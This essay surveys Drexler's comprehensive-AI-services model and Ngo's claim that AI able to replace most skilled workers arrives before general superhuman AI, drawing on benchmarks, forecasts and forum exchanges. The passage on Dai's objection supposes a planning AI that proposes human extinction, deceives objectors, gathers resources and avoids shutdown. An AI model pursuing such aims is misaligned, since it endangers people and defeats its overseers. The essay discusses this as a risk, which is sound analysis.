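# Will AI replace most skilled workers before it becomes generally superhuman? Gradual progress, breakthroughs and the order of arrival

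## The claim and what its words mean

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, as an alternative to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single machine that works like a mind with its own goals. Drexler expected a growing collection of AI services, each doing some task. Making a new service is also a task, so a collection that includes a service for making services could in time do anything that people can do. The model raises the question of whether AI will be able to take over most skilled work well before anyone builds a single system that matches or beats people at nearly everything, or whether the two abilities will arrive at about the same time.

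Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published *Comments on CAIS* on the discussion forum LessWrong in January 2019, after talking with Drexler about the model over several months. Ngo (2019) disagreed with many of Drexler's conclusions but was sympathetic to one empirical claim. As Ngo first worded it, AI services that are limited but still superhuman in many ways would come significantly before any single "strongly superhuman" AGI (artificial general intelligence).

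A commenter asked whether this wasn't already true, since computers have long been better than people at arithmetic. The commenter also asked whether Ngo expected some phase transition between existing software and the services he had in mind, or only that computers would surpass people at more and more tasks. The last question was what it would look like for the claim to be false, and whether that would mean hardly any progress for years and then suddenly AGI.

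Ngo conceded that the claim was "mealy-mouthed" and rewrote it. The new version is that developers will have AI services that can "replace humans at most cognitively difficult jobs" significantly before they have any single superhuman AGI. The copy on Ngo's blog, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), also defines such an AGI as one unified system that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. Ngo wrote "strongly superhuman" in his reply to the commenter, but only "superhuman" in the revised essay. Dropping "strongly" makes the claim harder to satisfy, because a less capable AGI can arrive sooner, which leaves the services less time to be first.

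Ngo also said his claim would fail if doing human jobs well takes capabilities close to AGI. He expected, roughly, a phase transition in which progress in automation would mostly need more data and engineering, while progress towards AGI would need algorithmic advances and a "cognition-first approach", presumably one that starts from how thinking works rather than from a particular job. He added that in the post itself he had endorsed a weaker claim, which he thought Drexler would accept.

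### Services, general systems and workers

According to Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which has the same title, a service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The bounds apply to what the system does and for how long, but not to what it knows. Shah's example is superintelligent translation, which would need a detailed grasp of engineering, history and science but would still be a service, because each job ends when the text is translated.

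So a service can come from a generalist system, which developers train for use across many domains, as well as from a specialist system, which they build for a single domain. A generalist system delivers a service whenever it drafts one contract or fixes one program and stops. In a retrospective on *Reframing Superintelligence* four years later, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well" even though language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Ngo had worried in 2019 that "service" was a fuzzy notion that might stop making sense once AI became much more powerful, and the generalist models partly support his worry. Their success doesn't refute the claim that services come first, but it makes a very broad service harder to distinguish from a general system.

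The other side of the comparison is general superhuman AI, the unified system in Ngo's definition. This is a high bar, because "any human" includes the best mathematician and the best trial lawyer, and one system has to match both. Other writers define AGI differently. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines it as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can, and reserves "superintelligence" for what might follow if that system improved itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats human-level AGI and progress beyond it as separate stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI primarily as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Under that last definition, Ngo's claim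 would lose most of its content, because AI that could do most skilled jobs would already be most of the way to being AGI, and the only remaining question would be whether it was one system or many.

Even on Ngo's definition, general superhuman AI can't strictly come before AI that can do most skilled jobs. A system that does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as any human can also do most cognitively difficult jobs, unless it costs more to run than the people it would replace. So the alternative to the claim that AI will replace most skilled workers first (the services-first claim) is that the two arrive together or nearly so, and the dispute is over the length of the gap. Ngo's condition for being wrong is that the jobs themselves need near-general ability, which would shrink the gap to almost nothing.

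The length of the gap also depends on what it takes to replace someone. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but has never replaced an accountant, who also has to decide which sums to do, chase missing receipts and take responsibility for the result. Ngo's first wording was flawed because a calculator could satisfy it. Current models are uneven in the same way, though less so. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes their profile across ten cognitive domains as "jagged", with excellent reading, writing and mathematics but poor long-term memory storage.

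Researchers try to measure part of the gap between doing tasks and doing a job with an AI's time horizon. This is the length of task the AI can complete at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a one-hour horizon may be very good at hour-long pieces of an accountant's work but still be unable to prepare a company's year-end accounts. But an AI doesn't have to work the way a person does to replace them. In Ngo's example, a system learns from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as humans do.

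AI that can replace workers is also different from AI that has replaced them. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk on AI and employment, divides the path into four stages, using software engineering as an example. Models gain capabilities, companies turn these into products such as coding agents, early adopters learn to use the products, and finally whole organisations restructure around them. The speaker expects the last stage to take decades and says it has not really started even in software. Ngo wrote "can replace", so his claim is about the first two stages and could be true even if firms still employed many lawyers.

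Forecasts show how much these definitions matter. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The survey is poor evidence for or against Ngo's services-first claim, whichever date comes first, because the two questions differ in more than the level of ability they describe. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. It also covers all labour, not just most of the cognitively difficult kind. Some of the 69-year gap is probably an effect of wording. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that outperformed humans at every task should be able to do every job, and Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can move estimates by ten to 15 years within a single definition.

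### Three meanings of "phase transition"

In physics, a phase transition is a change such as water freezing. In arguments about AI, the phrase has at least three meanings, and the 2019 exchange already mixed two ideas. The commenter asked about a break between existing software and future services. Ngo answered by describing a later change, between services and AGI, in what drives progress.

Ngo's phase transition is the point at which progress stops coming mainly from data and engineering and starts coming mainly from new algorithms. Data-driven progress comes from more or better examples, training tasks and feedback, with the learning method largely unchanged. An algorithmic advance is a change in the architecture or the learning method that gives abilities, or an efficiency, that more data alone would not. The transition doesn't have to be sudden. Computer chips went through something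 similar around 2005, when manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds by much and began to put several processor cores on each chip instead. The total computing power of a chip kept climbing throughout the change.

A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend, and its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. If a score has been rising by two points a year and one new system adds twenty, that is a ten-year discontinuity. A discontinuity can occur without new technology. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was several times larger than any ship before it, and its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, achieved this mostly by using much more of the iron and steam power that shipbuilders already had.

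An emergent ability is one that seems absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was mostly a much bigger version of GPT-2, and its average error in predicting text lay on the same smooth curve. Yet it could add three-digit numbers fairly reliably, while its smaller versions mostly failed. Such changes are abrupt relative to model size, so if developers release models in small enough steps, users may see the same ability improve gradually over several years.

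So a sudden jump in some skill between two model sizes doesn't support Ngo's expectation that general intelligence needs new algorithms, and a smooth trend in test scores doesn't count against it.

### Parts that can fail separately

Ngo's post and his reply to the commenter together contain three statements:

(a) data and engineering are enough to automate most cognitively difficult jobs;

(b) general intelligence needs algorithmic advances;

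(c) general superhuman AI comes significantly later than services that can do most of those jobs.

Only (c) is the services-first claim. Ngo uses (a) and (b) to explain why it might be true, but it could hold even if either were false. If (a) is false because skilled work needs some new way of learning on the job, services still come first provided researchers find that method early and it falls well short of full generality. If (b) is false, and more data and computing power are enough for existing methods to produce generally superhuman AI, services could still come first as an earlier stage of the same progress, although the gap would probably be shorter.

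Ngo's later writing gives some reason to doubt (b). In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, from September 2021, he thought it unlikely that humans had gone through a major transition in their underlying cognitive algorithms since they diverged from chimpanzees, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the time was so short. This evidence is about evolution and may not carry over to machine learning.

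A more awkward case arises if (a) and (b) are both true but (c) is false. Data and engineering could be enough for the jobs, general intelligence could need a new algorithm, and someone could find that algorithm next year, while companies are still collecting data for one profession after another. Even if we know that a breakthrough is necessary, we don't know when it will come. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised this point in the comments under Shah's summary. His best guess was that Drexler expected a delay because AGI, unlike CAIS, calls for "conceptual breakthroughs", and he asked why those should come later than the breakthroughs that CAIS itself needs. He also asked why nobody would build an AGI out of services, or use services to design one, as soon as that became possible. Shah agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to oblige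 everyone to accept his position. Dai's second question matters especially if the services include AI research automation, meaning AI systems that design, run and interpret AI experiments, since these might find the missing algorithm.

Ngo never said how many years "significantly" means. He came closest when he said there might be "massive societal shifts" well before AI becomes dangerous in the adversarial way that safety researchers usually discuss, which suggests a gap of years at least. If restructuring takes decades, as *What will be left for us to work on?* says, people would see only the start of those shifts even in a five-year gap.

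Ngo's claim is also only about what will happen. A stronger claim would be that services must come first, because no route to general superhuman AI avoids them. Ngo didn't say this, and Drexler wrote only of the "likely context" in which self-modifying agents would emerge, a world that already has superintelligent-level capabilities from other sources. That services are easier to build, or pay for themselves sooner, is enough to support "will". But a laboratory that put all its money into one general learner and sold nothing along the way could still build general superhuman AI first. The stronger claim excludes that possibility, so defending it takes an argument about intelligence itself, such as that general ability can only grow out of many narrower abilities. If AI cannot yet do a profession that is typical of skilled work, someone who believes "must" can conclude that general superhuman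 AI is a long way off, with more confidence than someone who believes only "will".

The order matters because it determines how much warning people get. If AI services that can replace most skilled workers arrive years before generally superhuman AI, the upheaval in skilled work will be a visible warning. There will also be time for what Drexler calls "unopposed preparation", in which people use advanced services to build defences before any dangerous general agent exists. If the two arrive at nearly the same time, governments need to have plans ready beforehand. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for rethinking long timelines, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research, but in this case those triggers may leave very little time to act.

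## The case that services come first

Drexler bases his argument about the order of arrival on how AI systems are ordinarily made. Researchers pick a task, choose a kind of model and a measure of success, collect data, and then train, test and release the model. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler assumes that this process will continue and asks how far it could go without anyone building a single self-improving machine. He concludes that it could lead to superintelligent abilities in every field. He thinks the process could also produce a single general agent, but that this would probably happen late and nobody would especially need it.

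### AI research as a set of tasks

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", as each generation designed a better one. Later writers mostly imagined this happening inside one system that rewrites itself. Drexler agrees that AI could speed up its own development but thinks this doesn't require a single self-rewriting system.

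Drexler argues that if advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up every human task, they will also automate and speed up the parts of AI research that people still do, and faster research will bring further advances. A sceptic therefore needs to name a task that AI will never do. In 2019, Drexler didn't think full automation was close. He expected new architectures and new ways of defining tasks to depend on human insight for some time, but he pointed out that even narrow automation helps. Programs could already search for good network designs within limits that people set, which let researchers try out their ideas sooner.

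AI research can also be split into separate jobs, such as developing a training algorithm, building a benchmark or designing a chip, and none of them requires every ability. If one system finds a better training algorithm, and engineers use it to train the next version of an AI that designs chips, AI improves without either system modifying itself. Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* (2025) gives an example from before AI did any of the work. For each new family of neural networks, researchers used to work out the gradients by hand, meaning the formulas for adjusting the network during training. Theano and later software automated that mathematics, which opened the field to many more people and, along with large datasets and faster chips, helped to start the deep learning boom. By 2025 Drexler believed that AI itself had begun to speed up AI research in a similar way.

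Drexler's collection of AI services gets its generality from a service that develops new services. He treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which doesn't have to belong to a single machine. He intends "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) to cover the same range of abilities as "general" in AGI. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One service interprets the request, others propose designs, train a model and test it, and another monitors the finished product and gathers feedback for the next version. Together they could produce a system that reads the scans, even if no existing service could do so.

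A collection of services that could do everything would still not be general superhuman AI in Ngo's sense until someone unified it, so the services-first claim is plausible partly because of how the terms are defined. How much the definitions contribute depends on how hard the services are to unify.

### Learning, competence and pooled experience

Drexler argues that people expect a single machine mind because of how they think about human intelligence. We call a child intelligent for how well she learns, and an expert intelligent for what he can do. Learning and ability usually go together in people, though a scientist who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two. They train a model, then release a fixed version that works without learning anything further.

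This matters for the order of arrival because a system can be competent enough to replace a worker without being able to learn any other trade. Conversely, Drexler notes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that even a fully general learning algorithm wouldn't by itself be good at anything, since it would still need time, information and computing power to learn each field. If someone discovered such an algorithm tomorrow, existing services would stay ahead of it in most professions for a while. The delay might be short, though, since computers read much faster than people, and slow reading is part of why people take years to learn law.

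Drexler also argues that AI can learn a job faster than any person, because developers can pool the experience of many machines. If N self-driving cars send their records to one training centre, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and each car's share of the training cost falls to 1/N. Drexler's example was Tesla, which was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. In a fleet of that size, a hazard one car would meet every fifty years turns up about 2,000 times a year. If engineers correct each new error promptly, only one car has to make it, and the chance that it will be any particular car is about 1 in N. People cannot copy skills from one head to another, so by Drexler's reckoning they spend millions of person-years every year learning elementary mathematics.

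This is a good reason to think that data can automate many jobs, because AI usually needs far more examples than a person does, and pooling supplies them. Pooling helps less where results come slowly, since a million copies of a forecaster would still have to wait ten years to find out whether a ten-year forecast was right. It also doesn't favour specialists over generalists. A company with one general model can pool what it learns from lawyers, doctors and programmers, and in 2023 Drexler himself described adapting large general models to particular tasks as "an even broader form of aggregated learning". Pooling therefore gives specialists an advantage over a machine that learns alone, as a person does, but little advantage over one large model that a company trains centrally.

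### What a single agent would add

Drexler uses "AGI agent" for something narrower than Ngo's unified system. He means an autonomous machine that modifies itself and pursues goals in the wider world. Some people thought such agents were unavoidable because any self-improving AI would turn into one. Drexler answers them with his account of AI research as separate tasks. Others thought AGI agents would be so valuable that nobody could resist building them.

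Drexler counters that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. No one service needs every skill, and a service that makes services can meet new demands as they arise. An agent with all the skills would therefore offer customers nothing they couldn't already buy. Separate services are also easier to check, because engineers can test each component by itself and have independent systems look for faults in one another's work. This argument covers buyers who want a job done, but Drexler acknowledges that some people would want to build AGI out of curiosity or because it is an old dream.

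Drexler also argued from the order in which abilities would appear. A system that could improve itself until it was superhuman at everything would first have to be good at building AI systems. Its developers would know it had this skill, having trained and used weaker versions, and they could set it to work on services before it became generally superhuman. Services get a head start in almost any such scenario, but only for as long as the system takes to go from skilled AI developer to generally superhuman. Drexler thought that AI research could become extremely fast once AI systems did most of it, which would make this period short.

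That leaves complexity. An AGI agent would need every function that the collection of services needs, including ways to acquire new skills and coordinate existing ones, all inside one autonomous agent. Drexler thinks people find the single agent simpler only because they picture it as a closed box and don't ask what is in it. In correspondence with Shah, he added that skills as different as organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning probably have few direct connections, so there is little reason to build them into one system.

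Any long delay before AGI depends on the premise that Dai picked out. *Reframing Superintelligence* states it on page 77, in a list comparing the two models: "AGI (but not CAIS) calls for conceptual breakthroughs", both to build it and then to use it safely. Drexler doesn't say what the breakthroughs would be. Two pages earlier he writes only that people widely regard AGI as needing them, which shows what people thought in 2019 but is only weak evidence that they were right. He also thought that services would lower the barriers to AGI, and that someone would probably build it "unless actively prevented".

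Drexler's plan for "unopposed preparation" needs a long delay between AI services and AGI agents, because people would have to run contests between simulated attackers and defenders to learn which defences to build. But he claims only that such services "can precede" AGI agents. This makes the plan possible but gives little reason to expect enough time for it.

### Wei Dai's objection

Dai's questions about the delay led to a long exchange, in the comments under Shah's summary, about whether Drexler had argued for it at all. When Dai asked which sections to reread, Shah listed six. Dai replied that most of them seemed to argue only that AGI wouldn't come before comprehensive services, and gave no reason why it should come later. The one exception he found was Drexler's remark that an AGI's abilities must all fit inside a single autonomous agent, but Dai couldn't see why that should be difficult.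 He suggested that someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, then give the combined system internet access so it could call on other services as needed.

Dai also thought that Drexler had overlooked a motive. If a quickly built AGI might let its owner take over the world before anyone had prepared defences, some people would build it for that reason alone, whatever its commercial value. Shah guessed that Drexler would deny that an AGI could do this, since it wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that if so, Drexler wouldn't have needed a special plan to defend the world against AGI.

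Shah's own argument for a delay was that it was unclear how to build a system that plans over long periods. The methods of the time produced systems that optimised over a limited stretch, such as one game or one translation. The only plausible route he saw to long-term planning was to train a powerful system by trial and error in a very complex environment, where only a long-term planner would do well. He didn't think combining limited services would produce such a planner. For example, a plan-maker that thinks for an hour and a plan-executor that carries out the next step would together be generally intelligent, he said, but they wouldn't develop the dangerous secondary aims, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, that almost any long-term goal encourages.

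Dai asked what would stop the plan-maker from answering a request for a cancer cure with a plan that involved human extinction and deceiving anyone who might object. Shah admitted that he had got this wrong. The dangerous aims would belong to the plan rather than the service that wrote it, and he felt that this made them easier to deal with, but he couldn't really say why. He also had an intuition that long-term planning is a deeper problem than the others on the way to comprehensive services, but wrote, "I don't really know why I have this intuition," before suggesting some possible sources.

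Part of the disagreement was about what "AGI" means. Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call Dai's combination an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained it as a whole towards one lasting goal, and its aim would depend on the request. Ngo's definition doesn't include goals, so the combination could meet it if it were capable enough and we counted it as one system.

Even so, Dai's objection doesn't eliminate the time gap in Ngo's claim. A system assembled from services has only their combined skills, plus any it can get by ordering new services. If services can replace people in most skilled jobs but not in the rest, the assembled system will have the same limits. It will become generally superhuman only when the services cover nearly everything at the level of the best human. Easy assembly therefore weakens Drexler's position more than Ngo's. It would bring AGI almost at the same time as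 comprehensive services, but services good enough for most jobs could still arrive well before either. How much earlier depends on how quickly coverage grows from most jobs to nearly all tasks, which Dai and Shah didn't discuss.

Assembly did turn out to be fairly easy. By 2025 researchers were doing roughly what Dai had described. Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, gives the example of Biomni, a system from a Stanford group in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. An AI agent helped to assemble the collection. Biomni can do much more than any of its parts, but it does biomedical research and isn't close to being good at everything.

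### Drexler's revisions

Drexler reviewed his earlier arguments in a 2023 retrospective. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models put translation, programming and medical advice into one system. He argued that this still fits his account because developers adapt a general model to a particular role with further training or instructions, and he concluded that "Generality facilitates specialization."

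Drexler's concessions matter more for the order of arrival. He wrote that language models suggested how one system could have broad abilities without all the complexity he had expected, "significantly (but not decisively) undercutting" his argument from complexity. He also wrote that general agents might be "more directly accessible than previously thought", and that people would probably build them even though services had reduced their value. Complexity was the only part of his case in which Dai had found any reason for general agents to be delayed. If one system learns broad skills in a single course of training, nobody has to integrate them afterwards, which removes much of the supposed difficulty. Drexler's separation of learning from competence held up better, since language models learn an enormous amount from text before they do any work.

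*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) accepts much of the original but criticises its neglect of foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. It argues that the original gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a model from scratch for each task in the economy. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Drexler did describe developers reusing existing components, though his examples were mostly narrow ones such as vision and speech recognition. A commenter on the 2023 piece went further and thought AI was heading towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Shah and Ngo had both expected integrated systems to win eventually.

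Drexler sees no such trend. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing* he describes the state of the art as "a pool of resources, not a thing", and argues that powerful agents would add surprisingly little value because other ways of organising AI are just as capable and easier to manage. He and the commenter may be counting systems differently. A company can train one model and run millions of copies of it, each with its own instructions and job. That's one system if we count models and millions if we count workers, and Ngo's phrase "one unified system" could mean either.

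*Orchestrating Intelligence* is Drexler's attempt to rebuild the case for specialists, this time on the economics of training. The computing needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of text in its training. Developers get the most from their computing by increasing both in step, so the cost grows roughly with the square of the model's size:

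cost ∝ parameters × training text ∝ parameters²

The budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would therefore pay for 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together, the 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many parameters as the large one, and Drexler infers that they could hold about 100 times as much information. Each would also be much cheaper to run.

But the same formula implies that the small models need far more text in total. Each trains on a hundredth as much as the large one, so 10,000 of them need a hundred times as much. If developers give them all the same text, they will mostly learn the same things, and the extra capacity will be of little use. For every model to learn something different, developers have to find different material for each, and the amount of writing about a subject such as cardiology is limited. Each specialist model also needs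 its own copy of basic skills, such as understanding a request.

Drexler says his figures cover only computing costs. A good specialist model also needs experts to choose its data and judge its results, and few of those experts work at AI companies, which had found it easier to spend money on training one general model. He expected AI assistants to remove this obstacle by helping experts such as cardiologists build models for their own fields. To describe how fast the industry was already changing, he printed an AI-written digest of a report by another AI system. He told readers that he hadn't verified it and asked them not to cite its details as facts. The essay is more useful for its reasoning about costs than as evidence of a trend.

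By this point Drexler had given large general models a permanent place among the services, as coordinators. They identify what the user wants, keep track of the context and assign work to specialists, much as an aircraft's prime contractor organises suppliers and leaves the engines to one of them. Drexler expects AGI to emerge as an "ecosystem" of this kind, in which general ability is itself a specialised role.

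This makes the order harder to judge. A coordinator with enough specialists might do nearly every cognitive task, and a customer who dealt only with the coordinator would have trouble telling it from Ngo's unified system. Drexler predicted in 2023 that the services people deal with directly would develop into "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". If such an arrangement counts as general superhuman AI, then services gradually become general superhuman AI, and the two milestones are separated only by the time it takes to go from doing most jobs to doing nearly every cognitive task.

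*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's overview of his position from around the start of 2026, still centres on services. He writes that systems with many components have become dominant, that someone may yet develop a unified agent, and that AI can accelerate its own progress without any breakthrough to "self" improvement. For large projects he recommends something like a human organisation. Competing models propose plans, people choose between them with advice from AI, specialised systems carry out limited tasks, and the results feed back into the next plan. This resembles Dai's planner and executor with a human decision in between, but Dai worried that someone would leave the human out to go faster.

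Drexler no longer forecasts what will come first. He describes his work as "not an exercise in prediction" and says he doesn't know which possibilities will become real, or when. He also hasn't replaced the premise about conceptual breakthroughs, so anyone who wants to defend a gap of several years needs another reason to think that general intelligence requires something that services don't.

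## The case that automation needs data and general intelligence needs new algorithms

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo gave his own reason for expecting a delay. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, had worked best on tasks with plenty of them. He thought this might continue, with networks never learning to reason in general ways. His hypothetical AI lawyer, trained on court documents, would be good enough for most clients because most new cases resemble old ones, although it might be useless in the first case under a new statute. Ngo also mentioned self-driving cars, which developers were training on huge amounts of recorded driving. If companies repeated this in one profession after another, they could automate most skilled work without general intelligence.

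Shah had a similar picture in mind when explaining to Dai why long-term planning seemed a deeper problem than the others. He thought machine learning was very good at learning tasks and very bad at learning explicit reasoning. He saw CAIS as a world in which nobody works out how to give machines human-level reasoning, and developers make up for this by using good simulators, gathering data from many copies of a system, and trying many designs and keeping the best.

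Ngo also described a variant in which only the first half of CAIS comes true. Companies train AI on labelled examples in every industry, and use trial and error for tasks that are as constrained as games or as undemanding as most physical labour. But the services never become comprehensive, and general agents developed in parallel eventually overtake them. Shah thought this was a good model, though not clearly better than Drexler's. It leaves the services-first claim open, because general agents could overtake the services either before or after the services can do most skilled jobs.

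In this variant, the tasks that AI still couldn't do by itself included fundamental research. That part has held up poorly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 by working with Anthropic's model Claude. People still do nearly all physical work. Ngo's mechanism can partly accommodate this. A computer can check a proof, so developers can give a model endless mathematical practice with reliable feedback, and that practice is also data. But this is very different from learning to imitate lawyers from old documents.

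### Skill and the efficiency of learning

The idea that success at particular tasks might not lead to general intelligence is older than deep learning. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed four common errors, the first of which is to assume that narrow and general ability lie on one continuum. People had made this error when they greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, and later GPT-3, as first steps towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had named it the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The comparison is a fair warning, but to judge whether a particular success is a step towards general intelligence, someone has to specify what is missing.

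In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher who previously worked at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and distinguished it from skill at a task. His example of skill without intelligence is a lookup table of what to do in each situation, which would work perfectly until something happened that wasn't in the table. Developers with enough data can therefore make a system skilled without making it any more intelligent. *ARC-AGI Series*, a page from ARC Prize, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded, distinguishes, as Ngo does, between automating valuable tasks, which AI can do, and a more open-ended ability that only humans have.

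Chollet and Ngo define AGI differently, though. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. Ngo's definition depends on how well a system does cognitive tasks, however it learned them. Shah pointed out in 2019 that AI services might perform nearly any task at a superhuman level while still needing more power, computing and examples than people do. A single unified system that did this would meet Ngo's definition but not Chollet's. So an obstacle to efficient learning would delay Chollet's AGI but might not delay Ngo's, unless learning an unfamiliar subject in a week counts as one of the cognitive tasks.

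Chollet built a test, ARC-AGI, for the ability he thought was missing. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help, and people find most of the puzzles easy.

For several years the results supported him. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early model of the kind that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet wrote that no GPT model had adapted to new tasks in this way. In a later post, which Willison also collected, he cautioned that the test was very simple, and that passing it showed a system had some ability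 to handle the unfamiliar but showed little about how close it was to a human.

On a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, models again scored far below people. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that o3 at medium effort scored 2.9% in April 2025, while the average person scored 60%. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by the knowledge their training covered, much as Ngo had expected in 2019. Chollet (2025) had made a similar point in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, saying that training on ever more text had "plateaued on true generalization".

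A year later the gap had closed. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, in which several copies of an openly available language model each write small programs that might perform the transformation and test them on the examples. A further stage inspects the results and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the entry's performance to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component. That sounds more like engineering than a new learning algorithm, although the underlying language model had benefited from years of earlier algorithmic work.

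ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, comes closer to what Chollet means by intelligence. It puts the player in a simple video game without explaining the controls, the rules or the goal. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. An AI gets full marks only if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

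At first, the models failed ARC-AGI-3 almost completely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. By July the best verified score was 7.78%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its private reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

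Chollet now expects AGI sooner as a result, and said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The score also counts only actions taken inside the game. It doesn't adjust for Astra's training on far more text than any person could read, although Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence discounts skill that comes from earlier experience.

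Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that outsiders knew little about how the system worked. They can't tell, for instance, whether OpenAI trained it on large numbers of similar games or found a better way for it to learn. Neither answer helps Ngo's argument much. If training on similar games was enough, data produced an ability that was supposed to need a new algorithm. If OpenAI found a new algorithm, it did so before anyone had shown that services could do most skilled jobs. Ngo could still be right if learning small games is only a minor part of general intelligence and the important algorithm is still undiscovered. To look for what AI still lacks, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

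### World models

Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the missing piece is a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. A small child learns by watching that a cup pushed off a table will fall, and most knowledge of this kind never appears in text. LeCun set out his alternative to language models in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022).

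Learning from video is harder than learning from text, because a language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a film. LeCun proposes having the network predict an abstract summary of the next moment and leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. In 2025 Meta trained a system of this type, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company to develop the approach.

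Language models have meanwhile begun to build a different sort of world model. When Astra plays an unfamiliar game, it writes itself compact notes on where the objects are, how they interact and which actions to take in what order. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes existing models do this more strictly. The model has to write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. Two months before Astra, Claude models using this software scored about 99% on the public games, with no change to their weights (the numbers fixed by training).

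Marcus, who had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated, but he said the key question was how robust the ability was. A game on a 64-by-64 grid is much easier to write as a program than a kitchen is, so LeCun may well be right that robots need something more. This matters less for the order of arrival than it might seem, since Ngo defined general superhuman AI by cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed every lawyer and mathematician but couldn't load a dishwasher might still meet his definition.

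### Learning on the job

Another common candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill while working. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a programmer's essay from August 2025, explains why it might matter. A released model stays fixed, but a new employee who spends the first day finding out where everything is and whom to ask is much more useful a year later. The programmer wrote that the models of 2025 did all their work "in their first hour on the job". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also named continual learning as the remaining gap when the company launched GPT-5.

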